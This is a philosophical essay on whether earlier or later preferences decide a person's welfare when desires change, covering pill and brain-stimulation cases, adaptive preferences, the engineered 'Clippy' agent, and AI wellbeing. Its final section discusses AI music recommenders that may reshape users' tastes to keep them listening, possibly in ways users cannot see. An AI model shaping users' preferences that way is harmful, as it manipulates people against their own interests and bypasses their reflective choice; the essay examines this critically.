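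A defender of the rule might say that at six she would have wanted to grow up if she had been fully informed. But information about marriage may well not interest a six-year-old, and if we give her an adult's interests along with the information, we are using the adult's preferences instead of the child's. The rule is also bad advice for adults. Under it, a young man who does not care what happens to him at seventy would have no reason to save for his old age, even if he knows he will care very much then.

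The opposite rule is to judge each option by the preferences the person will have if she takes it. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, illustrates the consequences with Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school. The school would make him a successful banker and give him a banker's preferences, including a love of competition and no appreciation of art. Paul cares about this change in his preferences, because people care which preferences they have as well as whether they satisfy them. A committed artist wants to go on appreciating art, and a loving husband wants to go on loving his wife. Voorhoeve calls preferences about combinations of a person's circumstances and preferences "extended preferences".

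He measures how far Paul's extended preferences are satisfied on a scale from 0, for the combination Paul thinks worst, to 1, for the one he thinks best. Gambles between these two combinations set the values in between. As an artist, Paul would be indifferent between staying as he is and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. He gives only 0.3 to being a successful banker with a banker's preferences, but if he became that banker, he would give his new life a 1.

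Business school takes Paul from 0.8 to 0.3 by his present preferences, and from 0.8 to 1 by the preferences he would have in each life. If we use the second calculation, anything that helps Paul remain an artist is worth less to him than whatever would turn him into a banker, because a banker's preferences are easier for him to satisfy. His wish to stay the kind of person he is counts for nothing. If we use the first, then even after he has become a contented banker, we must judge him by values he no longer holds and say that turning him back into an artist would benefit him.

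Averaging Paul's preferences over time doesn't help much. Suppose he was an artist for thirty years and then a banker for ten, and we weight his preferences by how long he has had them. Evening classes that revived his taste for art would then improve his welfare, even though he sees no point in going to them.

Voorhoeve's scale may exaggerate the advantage of preferences that are easy to satisfy. It assigns 1 to each person's best outcome, so a man who most wants a full drawer of paperclips scores 1 when he gets it, even if he likes it only mildly. If we instead measured how strongly each outcome appealed to him, a mild liking would score lower than a passion. But a pill could give him a passion for paperclips as easily as a mild liking, so a better scale would not remove the difficulty.

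A change of taste raises the question of whether earlier or later preferences decide what is good for a person only when her extended preferences change too. Voorhoeve imagines a woman who cares only about pleasure and goes from preferring fish to preferring steak. We can judge each dinner by the pleasure it gives her, because pleasure is what she wanted both before and after the change. Voorhoeve sets aside changes that result from coercion, oppression or damage to a person's ability to think, since these might discredit her later view. His argument is therefore about people whose friends or surroundings gradually changed them, and it shows that preference theories have a problem even if they can justify disregarding the technician's changes.

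He suggests giving up satisfied preferences as the measure of welfare, at least for public purposes such as deciding what justice requires. He would instead use a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, family, friends and success in one's main projects. The list would include whatever helps people keep or develop the tastes they want to have. It would therefore give Paul's wish to remain an artist some weight without letting his preferences at one time decide everything. But on this measure, paperclips would add very little to the welfare of the woman who wants them.

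### Dorsey's solution

Dorsey tries to show that a preference theorist can tell Faith to take the tests. He first asks what is good for a person who gets what she wants. If a woman wants an apple and has one, the good thing might be the apple, or it might be the combination of wanting an apple and having one. If it is the combination, Faith's pill looks attractive, because it produces such a combination. Dorsey says the good is the thing wanted. Faith wants to be an astronaut and does not want to be a pilot, so being an astronaut is good for her and being a pilot is not.

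This is not enough to rule out the pill, because if Faith takes it, being a pilot will become good for her, and she will already be one. So Dorsey adds that prudence, which here means acting for the sake of one's own good, gives a person reason to promote what is good for her independently of the act she is considering, but not to make new things good for her. Similarly, someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but that is no reason to make more promises just to keep them.

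We can list Faith's goods in order of how strongly she wants them. Passing the tests would get her something on the list, while the pill would change the list itself. Dorsey concludes that changing what one will want, considered by itself, is "simply aprudent", meaning neither prudent nor imprudent. But taking the pill also means not becoming an astronaut, which is a loss by Faith's current list, so his view can favour the tests.

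Dorsey's view accounts for growing up better than a rule that always defers to earlier preferences. The six-year-old has no prudential reason to start liking olives, but once she likes them they are good for her, and no one needs to regard her adult tastes as a misfortune. Likewise, the prospect of wanting paperclips gave the woman in the paperclip case no reason to have the operation. Once she wants them, a box of paperclips benefits her, and she would be imprudent to throw it away. A preference theorist can say this without accepting Fehige's claim that satisfied desires never add anything to a life.

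But the view has a drawback, because Dorsey allows that the pill may leave a person with more wellbeing. He describes an athlete who can pursue his Olympic ambitions, with mixed results, or take a pill that makes him want nothing more than to be competent at shuffleboard, which he easily will be. By the usual calculation, the pill makes him better off. Dorsey nevertheless denies that taking it is the prudent choice, and says that it would be a terrible tragedy to be content with shuffleboard. Most people will share the feeling. But anyone who thinks it would be a tragedy for the athlete presumably thinks he would be worse off, and Dorsey has just granted that he would be better off. The feeling is therefore poor support for the claim that accepting less wellbeing than one could have can be the prudent choice.

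Yu also objects that people sometimes have prudential reasons to change what they want. One of Yu's examples is a diner who likes Japanese food but would love Burmese food far more if she ever tried it. Another is someone who wants to be a violinist but has no talent for music, and would be poor and miserable as a violinist but happy as an engineer. A third is a man who badly wants to be taller but can't be, and who would be much better off if he came to want the height he has.

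Dorsey could answer the first two examples by pointing to earlier wants. The diner already wanted a delicious meal, and the would-be violinist already wanted to pay the rent and think well of herself. The man who wants to be taller may also want to stop feeling bad about it. But suppose he has no such want and will spend fifty years wishing to be taller unless he gets rid of the wish. Dorsey must then say that the man has no prudential reason to get rid of it, which is hard to believe.

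### Old desires and new ones

Dorsey's claim about prudence resembles one that Brian Barry made in 1989 about what preference theorists should value. Replying to Rawls's complaint about the bare person, Barry said that Rawls had misread preference theorists as wanting there to be as many satisfied desires as possible. He thought it more plausible to read them as saying that it is good to satisfy the wants people actually have.

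Barry borrowed this wording from population ethics, the study of how to value bringing people into existence. Jan Narveson had said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Barry suggested that preference theorists might likewise favour making desires satisfied but be neutral about making satisfied desires. They would then favour delivering paperclips to someone who already wants them, but be neutral about using an operation to create that desire and then satisfying it.

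One of Fehige's examples makes the slogan attractive. Someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. It is hard to see how this benefits her. The procedure also seems backwards, because desires are supposed to guide what people do to the world, and someone who arranges to want whatever is about to happen seems to be cheating.

Other examples count against the slogan. Introducing a friend to a hobby she comes to love looks like a benefit, and a person who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing something. The slogan also makes it hard to explain why early death is bad for some people. A carefree teenager may have hardly any desires about her life after twenty. If she dies, she loses decades of forming desires and satisfying them. Someone who is neutral about new satisfied desires cannot count most of that loss, because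 the teenager did not yet have those desires.

The slogan's implications are also unclear when an installed desire is frustrated. Suppose the technician gives the woman her craving for paperclips and she cannot get any. He has clearly harmed her. But if adding a satisfied desire does her no good because she did not have that desire beforehand, it is not obvious why adding a frustrated one would harm her. Population ethics has the same puzzle, since many people think there is no duty to create happy children but it is wrong to create a child who will be miserable.

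A preference theorist could be neutral about new desires, whether satisfied or frustrated, but few would accept the implication that the technician has done nothing bad for the woman by giving her a hopeless craving. He could follow Fehige and count only the frustration, but then the most satisfied life possible is no better than no life. Or he could count both and give up the slogan. Dorsey's account of prudence has a similar problem. If Faith considers a pill that will make her want to be queen of Denmark, the account implies that the change in her wants is by itself neither prudent nor imprudent. Dorsey can appeal to her existing wish not to be miserable, which will be enough in most cases, but not if the new desire is about something she never learns of, so that its frustration never upsets her.

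A preference theorist also cannot simply leave out desires that do not exist yet. Suppose the woman's sister hears on Monday that the technician will operate on Tuesday. She cannot stop him, so she orders a large box of paperclips to arrive on Wednesday. The order surely benefits the woman, even though she has no interest in paperclips on Monday. But if the theorist counts future desires no matter who is acting, the technician can also claim to benefit the woman by operating and then supplying her with paperclips.

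One proposal would make wellbeing relative to whoever is judging it. A desire would not count from the point of view of someone who can still decide whether it will exist, but it would count from everyone else's. The sister could then say that paperclips will benefit the woman, while the technician could not use the coming craving to justify the operation. But this has strange results. The woman cannot prevent the operation either, so she ought to look forward to the craving as a benefit, even though the technician cannot regard it as one. A week later, the technician can no longer affect whether she has the craving, so he too may look back on the operation as a benefit.

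Dorsey avoids these results by making a claim about reasons instead of wellbeing. The sister can have a reason to buy paperclips on Monday while the technician has no reason to operate on Tuesday, because what people have reason to do depends on what they can do. But how well a woman's life goes should not depend on who is assessing it.

### Parfit's drug and the shape of a whole life

Parfit's offer of an addictive drug is the best-known case of creating desires in order to satisfy them. A woman who accepts it at thirty and lives to seventy will satisfy an extremely strong desire about 14,600 times. Parfit stipulates that the drug gives her no pleasure and that the supply never fails.

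Under Barry's slogan, a preference theorist could decline on her behalf, because she has none of these desires yet. Parfit's own remedy excludes these desires no matter when she has them, because it counts only preferences about her life as a whole. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, also gives priority to attitudes towards a whole life. He argues that these attitudes cover more than desires about particular events do, because they concern how the events fit together and unfold over time.

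But an injection could change these attitudes too, as the technician's operation did. Suppose the drug also made the woman think that a life organised around her morning dose was the best she could have had. Her earlier and later preferences about her whole life would then conflict, and someone told to consult preferences about whole lives would still not know which one to consult.

Bykvist proposes a rule for choosing between such preferences. He imagines a philosopher who can take a teaching job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden. The philosopher will prefer whichever life he chooses. Another person is deciding whether to marry, and knows she will prefer whichever option she rejects. Neither can find out which life is better by asking which they would prefer, because the answer depends on which life they lead.

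Bykvist shows that two plausible principles can contradict each other. The first is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The second is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. He imagines someone with the following attitudes, where a positive number means that she favours a life, a negative number means that she is against it, and zero means that she is neutral.

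| | Her attitude to life A | Her attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life B | 8 | 6 |

She prefers A in both rows, so by the second principle A is better for her. But she would be neutral about A if she led it and would favour B if she led it. By the first principle, B is good for her and A is not, so A cannot be better for her.

Bykvist gives up the second principle. In his view, we should compare the attitude she would have to A while leading A, which is 0, with the attitude she would have to B while leading B, which is 6, so B is better. He supports this with a more extreme example, in which someone would detest both lives if he led the first and love both if he led the second, by 20 points in each case. This person would be indifferent between the lives whichever one he led, but it would be absurd to call them equally good for him when he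 would hate living one and love living the other. Bykvist concludes that how a person would feel about a life if she didn't lead it has no bearing on how good it is for her.

He considers whether full information would remove such conflicts. It would remove some. A man who wants to marry only if he will still want to be married afterwards will lose interest when he learns that he won't. But people's ideals do not depend on whether they will still hold them later. Someone who wants to be honest in old age wants this even if she will have become dishonest by then and no longer mind. Deferring to a person's actual preferences does not help either if these depend on his choice. The philosopher's life would then be best for him only if he chose it, which does not help him decide.

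Bykvist's rule is plausible for the philosopher and the fiddler, but it can also imply that the technician makes someone's life better by engineering her preferences. Suppose he could operate on a newborn girl so that she would spend her life among paperclips and favour that life to degree 10. Without the operation, she would live an ordinary life and favour it to degree 6. Bykvist's rule implies that the paperclip life is better for her and that the horror her ordinary self would feel at the idea is irrelevant.

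Bykvist can resist this conclusion because he assumes that the attitudes he compares are rational, autonomous and authentic, and an engineered love of paperclips may not qualify. He also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, and he says that his rule does not settle conflicts between preferences at different times, or what to say about creating new desires and satisfying them. Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for years, and the pill would change her mind halfway through her life, so his rule does not yet cover her.

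### What Faith may also want

Yu thinks preference theorists have conceded too much about Faith, because the description of her case leaves out desires she very probably has. She may want to keep the desires that make her who she is, as a lifelong Red Sox fan wants to go on caring whether the team wins. She may not want to change her mind by artificial means. People do not worry when friends gradually bring them to appreciate classical music by playing it for them, but they would worry at least a little if they learned that a medicine had caused the change. And she may want a meaningful life, in which she works towards a goal and reaches it, instead of giving up at the last moment for no apparent reason.

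Any one of these desires makes the options unequal. Yu supposes that Faith has one hidden desire, to keep her ambition, with a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut satisfies this desire and scores 8, while taking the pill frustrates it and scores 2. A critic might reply that the pill could also give her an equally strong desire to lose her ambition. Yu answers that this would only cancel the frustration, raising the pill's score to 5, which is still below 8. The table shows these two cases and three others.

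| What the pill does, besides changing her ambition | Tests | Pill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and she has no hidden desire | 5 | 5 |
| Frustrates her hidden desire | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Also adds an opposite desire of strength 3 | 8 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 |
| Also adds an opposite desire of strength 6 | 8 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 |
| Replaces her hidden desire with an opposite one of strength 3 | 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 |

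Yu admits that Faith should be neutral in the fourth case, but considers this a minor drawback. Perhaps Faith would still have a reason of self-respect to honour her commitments, but that would not be a reason of self-interest. The last row, which Yu does not discuss, is more troublesome because it does not require an unusually strong new desire. The pill already removes Faith's wish to be an astronaut, and there is no obvious reason it could not also remove her wish to keep wanting that. If it does, no frustrated desire is left to subtract.

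Yu uses the example of a small child who wants chocolate ice cream to show that neutrality can be the right answer. The child could have chocolate, or she could acquire an equally strong desire for vanilla and have that. If she has no further desires about the matter, neither option is better for her. Yu thinks Faith without hidden desires is in exactly the same position, and that we resist the comparison only because we cannot really imagine such a person.

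That may well be true of most people's reaction to Faith. Yu's explanation also helps with the contrast between paperclips and gamelan, because a woman who objects to artificial changes in her mind loses something when a technician changes her desires that she does not lose when a friend plays gamelan records for her. But this makes the objection to the technician depend on what she wants. If she did not mind artificial changes and did not want to keep her old desires, Yu's theory would imply that she should have the operation whenever it raised her total, which critics of preference theories will see as the original problem.

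### Whether the pill kills the person who takes it

In a 1980 article on prudence, Phillip Bricker held that taking a "complacency pill", which leaves a person content with things as they are, amounts to suicide. If this is literally true, it settles which preferences decide. The satisfied desires after the pill would belong to someone new, so the person deciding whether to take it has nothing to gain.

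Dorsey's case makes this hard to believe as a general explanation. After taking her pill, Faith would have the same memories, skills, friends and job, and would differ only in no longer wanting to go into space. If that change killed her, then anyone who gave up a long-held ambition would die too. Yet her pill seems a bad choice for much the same reason as the complacency pill, so the same explanation should apply to both.

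Yu also says that Faith would lose an important part of who she is, but distinguishes this from ceasing to exist. A man who loved poetry and no longer cares for it is not the same person in the everyday sense. His wife may miss the man she married, but she doesn't think he has died.

Bricker's view is more plausible for a pill that changes everything a person cares about. The cellist who wakes up wanting only paperclips has lost her music, her love of the sea and her affection for her brother, all in one night. Some philosophers think that a person survives only if enough of her psychology continues, and they might doubt whether the cellist has survived. But she still has her memories, her beliefs and her knowledge of how to play. And if someone told her before she took the pill that the woman who woke up the next morning would have a terrible toothache, she would probably dread the toothache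 as her own. (Bernard Williams used a similar test.)

Calling the change a death also implies that reversing it would kill someone. If the pill killed the cellist, the woman who now loves paperclips is a different person, and an antidote that restored the cellist's desires would kill her. Most people would see the antidote as a treatment for one patient, though they may disagree about whether to give it to her against her will. It seems better to treat "suicide" as a strong way of describing how much she would lose by the standard of what she wanted before the pill. Someone who prefers the later standard can accept that description and still say she is better off.

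### A patient with two states of mind

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease whose doctors in the Netherlands had to ask him which of two states of mind he wanted to live in. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes to stimulate his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. The stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and his doctors judged him mentally incompetent.

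Adjusting the stimulation returned the patient's mood to normal and restored his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) recall that the range of workable settings had narrowed as the disease progressed, until no setting relieved these symptoms without making him manic. He could live in a nursing home, mentally well but severely disabled, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself reasonably well.

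The patient's doctors considered him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, so they asked him then, and he chose to live with it. He entered a chronic ward of the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal committal, as he wished.

He presumably wanted to be able to get out of bed, and the stimulation would let him do so, though it would also change his state of mind. His choice therefore differs from Faith's, because he was not offered new desires as a substitute for getting what he wanted. Dorsey can say that his choice was prudent, even if it also altered what he would go on to want, because it served a desire he had independently of the stimulation.

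Another possible motive, suggested by the philosopher Kraemer, is that the patient felt more like himself when stimulated and found his unstimulated life alienating. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this reading speculative because it rests on her interpretation and not on anything he said. A simpler explanation is that he was willing to accept a good deal to avoid being bedridden, as many people would be. If Kraemer were right, however, the patient would have been endorsing his manic preferences while clear-headed, whereas neither Faith nor the cellist endorses her modified preferences before taking her pill.

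His preferences are also hard to sort into those from before the change and those from after it, because he had lived with stimulation for three years when he made the choice, and his doctors could bring back his unstimulated state by turning a setting down. They gave his unstimulated preference authority because he was competent when he expressed it, not because of when it came. Always following his latest preference would have let a manic demand to leave the ward and borrow more money override the choice he had made with a clear head, while always following his earliest would have meant he could never change his mind. If his doctors had switched the stimulation off again a year later and he had told them, calmly and with full insight, that he now preferred the nursing home, they would have had good reason to listen.

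## Whether the origin of a preference can disqualify it

The Dutch patient's doctors deferred to what he wanted when he was thinking clearly. Some philosophers similarly hold that a preference bears on a person's wellbeing only if she acquired it in the right way. A preference theorist has good reason to find this view attractive, because it would let him disregard the woman's craving for paperclips without calling paperclips worthless or favoring her earlier preferences over her later ones.

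He then has to describe the right way for a preference to form without referring to what the preference is for. If he rules out brain surgery because it tends to leave people wanting silly things, he is relying on a view about which things are silly, and the origin of the preference no longer matters to his argument.

### Sour grapes and autonomous standards

In a fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes, so he decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The political theorist Jon Elster discusses this kind of change in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He criticizes utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If people have learned to want very little because they are poor, a society can score well on this measure by keeping them poor.

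Elster contrasts sour grapes with learning. Someone who tries living in the country and finds that it suits her will probably still prefer it if she has to move back to town, whereas the fox would want the grapes again as soon as he could reach them. Elster also contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do, which he calls character planning. The fox's preference changed without his intention or awareness, and Elster does not consider such a preference autonomous. He does not define autonomy directly, but treats autonomous wants as those that remain after excluding the ones produced by sour grapes and a few similar mechanisms.

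The woman who craves paperclips is not much like the fox, because nobody took away her options and offering her more would not cure her. To exclude her craving, Elster would have to add the technician's operation to his list of mechanisms, and he would need a reason for adding it. The reason can't be just that she didn't decide to have the desire, because people don't decide to be hungry or to fall in love either.

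The philosopher Wayne Sumner offers a more direct way to exclude a modified preference. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that a person is doing well if she is satisfied with her life and her assessment of it is informed and autonomous. An assessment is informed if learning the facts she is missing would not change it, by her own standards. A woman who is happy with a husband she wrongly believes to be faithful may fail this condition. An assessment is autonomous if the person's standards are really her own, and Sumner thinks we should doubt this when we suspect indoctrination, brainwashing, programming or something similar.

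The paperclip-wanter is well informed, but she fails the second condition because the technician programmed her. Sumner can therefore set aside her glowing report on her life without criticising paperclips as a goal. Failing the condition might mean only that her report loses its authority, which leaves open whether paperclips are good for her. It might instead mean that her happiness does her no good, but then the condition seems too strong. If the technician had given her a love of swimming, and she had swum in the sea with delight most mornings for thirty years, it is hard to believe that none of those mornings would have been good for her.

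A baby has no autonomous standards, yet warm milk is good for him. Sumner's defender can answer that the autonomy condition applies only to those capable of autonomy. But that implies that if the technician gave a dog the same love of swimming, the dog would benefit from swimming while the woman would not.

### Preferences that survive the facts

Another proposal is that a preference counts only if the person would still have it when fully informed. This can serve as an indirect test of origin if people tend to lose badly formed preferences when they learn the facts.

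Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), imagined a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments, while nobody praises, threatens or rewards her. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this procedure. He expected many bad desires and aversions to fade, because he thought people often acquire them by association. A man who fears dogs because one knocked him over when he was three should become less afraid as he keeps recalling how harmless most dogs are.

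The craving for paperclips did not come from any association, so the procedure has nothing to undo. If the craving survives the procedure, Brandt must call it rational.

Railton's version, from 1986, separates a person from her adviser, who is herself with full information and faultless reasoning. What is good for her is what the adviser would want her to want if the adviser were about to take her place. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, would want him to want clear fluids instead.

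The paperclip-wanter's adviser would know her whole history, including what the technician did. If the operation left some of her old affections in place, a vivid sense of what her friends once meant to her might revive those affections, and the adviser might then want her to want her friends back. But if it left none, the adviser would be grateful to the technician despite knowing what he did.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that the usual conditions for idealising a preference include calm, time to reflect and freedom from pressure. But some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Franklin and colleagues conclude that what counts as an idealised preference depends on the person's meta-preferences, her preferences about what her preferences should be. They add that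 a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If they are right, a technician could change what a woman would ideally want just by changing how much she values calm reflection.

### Putting one's aims in order

Connie Rosati's account of preference formation starts from the fact that nobody can have everything she wants, because money is limited, life is short, and some pursuits become impossible with age. So each of us has the practical task of forming a coherent, stable and attractive ordering of our aims, which Rosati describes as developing a conception of our good. On this kind of account, a preference bears on a person's good through its place in an ordering that she has formed as an autonomous being.

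The paperclip-wanter's ordering meets most of these conditions. It is coherent, with paperclips at the top and everything else far below. It is stable if the craving is permanent, and she finds it attractive. It fails the condition that she form it herself, because the technician put paperclips at the top.

But she may do much of the ordering of her preferences afterwards. She sells her piano to make room for shelves, turns down a job abroad because the postal service there is unreliable, and twice considers giving up her paperclip collection but decides to keep it. After twenty years of this, it would be odd to insist that the ordering is still the technician's. If it became hers at some point, the requirement only delayed when paperclips became good for her.

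### What a thorough pill changes

The pill that replaced all of the cellist's desires is a more severe test for these proposals than the original operation was. The argument against relying on full information runs as follows:

1. What a person would want if she were fully informed depends partly on what she cares about already, because facts alone do not make anyone want anything.
2. A thorough pill changes everything she cares about, including which preferences she wants to have and how she wants to form them.
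3. So it also changes what she would want if she were fully informed.
4. So after she has taken the pill, her fully informed preferences cannot be counted on to favour what she wanted before.

Someone might deny the first premise and hold that any fully informed person who reasoned well would come to want friends more than paperclips. This would rescue the test, but its result would no longer depend on what this particular woman is like, because everyone would reach the same conclusion whatever they started out wanting. The test's defender would then hold a view close to an objective list theory.

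He might instead consult a fully informed version of the woman as she was before the pill, who would probably have refused it. But he would then be judging her by preferences she no longer has, which is the same problem he faces with the artist who became a banker.

A person may also choose the pill autonomously. Suppose the cellist has grieved over her brother for years. She reads everything previous patients have written about the pill, thinks about it for a year, talks it over with people who have nothing to gain, and takes it. Her new love of paperclips is then a case of character planning. Franklin and colleagues also take a test from the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to influences that leave a person unable to understand correctly why she has a preference because she was unaware of the process that caused it. The cellist's preference passes this test because she knows the pill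 caused it.

Suppose that the cellist's neighbour has the same craving because someone slipped the same pill into her tea. A requirement of autonomous formation implies that Tuesday's delivery of paperclips benefits the cellist but not her neighbour. The neighbour was seriously wronged and the cellist was not, but it is difficult to see how that wrong could make the paperclips less good for the neighbour. It is also difficult to see how the cellist's autonomy could make them better for her. Someone who thinks she made a terrible bargain will not change his mind on hearing how carefully she thought about it.

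A defender of the requirement could make it stricter, so that every preference must come from a process that responds to what its object is like. This would exclude both women's love of paperclips, but it would also exclude a man's love of the football club his father supported, if he would have loved any other club just as much had his father supported it. Going to the club's matches still seems to be good for him.

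### Changing only the origin

Most comparisons between natural and artificial preferences vary several things besides origin, including what the person wants, how much she enjoys it and what she gave up for it. To see whether origin matters by itself, we need pairs of cases that differ only in the preference's origin.

Ruth's parents sang every evening, and she grew up loving choral music. Nell had no strong interests until she took a pill that gave her the same love. The two women now sing equally well, enjoy singing equally and know equally well what it is like. Neither wants anything that conflicts with singing. It is hard to find any reason to think that Ruth benefits more from singing than Nell does.

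We can then change what they love. Suppose parents surround their daughter with paperclips, praise her for every box she fills, and turn the conversation back to paperclips whenever she mentions anything else. By adulthood, she wants paperclips more than anything else. The table below gives the judgements I expect most readers to make about each preference.

| | Choral singing | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
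| From her upbringing | Good for her | A poor thing to live for |
| From a pill | About as good for her | About as poor |

The judgements depend on whether the preference is for singing or for collecting paperclips, and hardly at all on whether upbringing or the pill produced it. Anyone who shares them seems to object to what the technician made the woman want, not to his making her want it. A preference theorist cannot explain the judgements that way. He can say that singing brings company and paperclips do not, or that a childhood spent among paperclips deprived the girl of other things she would have wanted. But if we suppose that the collectors have a lively club and that collecting did not frustrate any other want, he has to treat all four preferences alike.

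In the next pair of cases, both treatments are drugs that act on the brain. A woman of sixty who loved her garden and her grandchildren has been depressed for two years and no longer wants to see either. One drug would bring her old wants back. The other would not restore them but would give her equally strong new wants, for model railways and cold baths. Most people would choose the first drug for her, and few would say that her love for her grandchildren no longer shows what is good for her because a drug revived it. So a preference can show what is good for someone even if it came from acting directly on their brain.

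To explain the difference by saying that the first treatment removes an interference and the second adds one, we have to assume that what she wanted before the depression is the right standard. That standard can't be applied to a man who has been depressed since childhood and has no earlier wants to recover. But it would still be kind to give him a treatment that made him want things for the first time.

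An ideal treatment would probably leave open what the patient came to want. He might try gardening and keep it up if he liked it, much as Mr B. had to hear Johnny Cash before he wanted to hear more. The technician, by contrast, fixed what the paperclip-wanter would want. This is a good reason to trust the recovered patient's preferences more, but it concerns how well preferences respond to later experience, not how they originated. A pill could produce preferences that respond to experience better than those produced by a strict enough upbringing.

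The last pair compares the woman whom a technician made to want paperclips with a being that wanted them from the start, often called Clippy in discussions of AI. Clippy gave up no friends and has no earlier wants to consult, so objections based on what the woman lost do not apply to it. An objection to the origin of her craving does apply, because an engineer chose Clippy's desire just as the technician chose hers. If that origin disqualifies a preference, nothing Clippy was built to want could be good for it. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) do not treat such an origin as disqualifying. They discuss language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act on goals and memories stored as text. One agent in a simulated town started with the written goal of planning a Valentine's Day party and invited all the other residents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue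 that such an agent has desires on most theories of desire, and therefore has wellbeing if wellbeing consists in satisfying desires.

They also consider Heathwood's stricter view, on which only what truly appeals to someone counts. They suggest that an agent might be truly attracted to an action only if it reasoned its way there from its basic goals, which would exclude an addict whose desires a drug has hijacked. Clippy passes this test when it works out how to get more wire. But the woman passes it too when she works out where to put more shelves. To exclude her, the test would have to cover where her basic goal came from, and it would then need an exception for Clippy, whose basic goal also came from someone else. (If Clippy feels nothing, many people will doubt that anything could be good for it, but that doubt is about its lack of feeling and would apply whatever its origin.)

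### When people stop wanting what they cannot have

The longest-running dispute about the origin of preferences concerns adaptive preferences, which people form in response to limited options. The economist Amartya Sen worried that people who live in lasting deprivation, such as landless labourers and dominated housewives, learn to take pleasure in small mercies. Their desires may then be well satisfied even though their lives are going badly. Many philosophers have concluded that theories that respect preferences need an exception for adaptive ones.

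Dorsey, who devised the case of Faith, disagrees. He argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that whatever is wrong with these preferences is explained by something other than their being adaptive. Two examples support him. A promising footballer wrecks his knee at nineteen and comes to love coaching children. His new preference is a response to limited options, but hardly anyone would find it worrying. A rich woman with every option open to her comes to want only to do as her husband tells her. Her preference is not adaptive, yet it will trouble most people who are troubled by Sen's housewife.

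Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* likewise argues that many adaptive preferences that other philosophers have dismissed as irrational are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test for telling the good ones from the bad is whether the person endorses them, or would endorse them, on reflection. The footballer's love of coaching passes this test easily. The craving for paperclips also passes, and the housewife's deference may pass if her upbringing also shaped the standards she uses when she reflects.

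*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) replies to Dorsey with a psychological and semantic account of what makes such preferences problematic. One possible fault in the fable is that the fox believes the grapes are sour without evidence, because the belief makes it easier to go without them. The footballer does not have to persuade himself that professional football is dull in order to love coaching. If the fault is a convenient false belief, however, we can detect it by checking whether the person is correctly informed, without considering whether the preference is adaptive.

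Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for her from another. For example, a girl of seventeen longs to be a doctor in a country that does not train women. She marries and has four children, and by forty-five she cares deeply about her household and has lost interest in medicine. To use invented figures, a medical career would have been worth 10 to her at seventeen, while at forty-five her household is worth 7 and a medical career would be worth only 2. Judged by her values at forty-five, her adaptive preference is good for her, since 7 is more than 2, but judged by her values at seventeen, she has missed something better, since 10 is more than 7.

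This lets us condemn what the country did to the girl without telling the woman that she is wrong to love the life she has. But it requires a way to compare what medicine was worth to the girl with what the household is worth to the woman, the kind of comparison Voorhoeve found so difficult.

Terlazzo uses transformative experiences, such as having children, to explain how new things can become good for a person. The paperclip-wanter had no such experience of paperclips. But if these experiences matter because they change what a person most deeply cares about, the operation did that too. Terlazzo's argument would then imply that paperclips are now good for her, although they were bad for her from her earlier point of view. This conclusion is close to what Dorsey says about Faith, and it does not depend on where the new preference came from.

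Dorsey's claim is about what makes a preference good or bad for someone to satisfy. A preference's origin can still matter to an outsider trying to find out how well a person's life is going. If a labourer would have learned to be content with almost any wage, an official assessing his living conditions has reason to check what he eats and how often he is ill before taking his contentment as a sign that all is well. The official can do this and accept that the labourer's few satisfied desires do him good.

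### AI systems that shape their users' wants

Writers on AI have begun to apply these tests to systems that change what their users prefer, though so far they have offered more argument than evidence. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a music service that recommends songs based on what a person listens to. The recommendations change what she listens to, and Franklin and colleagues argue that this changes what she likes. They cite psychological research suggesting that preferences and behaviour influence each other.

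To separate acceptable changes from manipulation, they appeal to meta-preferences and to preferences about how one's preferences form, which they call preference-change preferences. A listener might be pleased to end up loving gamelan and still object if the service had used subliminal messages to make her love it. They think the European Commission recognised this in its 2021 draft AI law, which prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause harm. They also draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who considers an influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice.

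A music service changes people's tastes by playing them songs, so in this respect it resembles the friend with the gamelan records more than the technician. It differs from the friend if it selects songs to keep people listening, whether or not the music is good for them. It may also fail Colburn's test, since a user who does not know how the service selects songs may misunderstand why her taste has changed.

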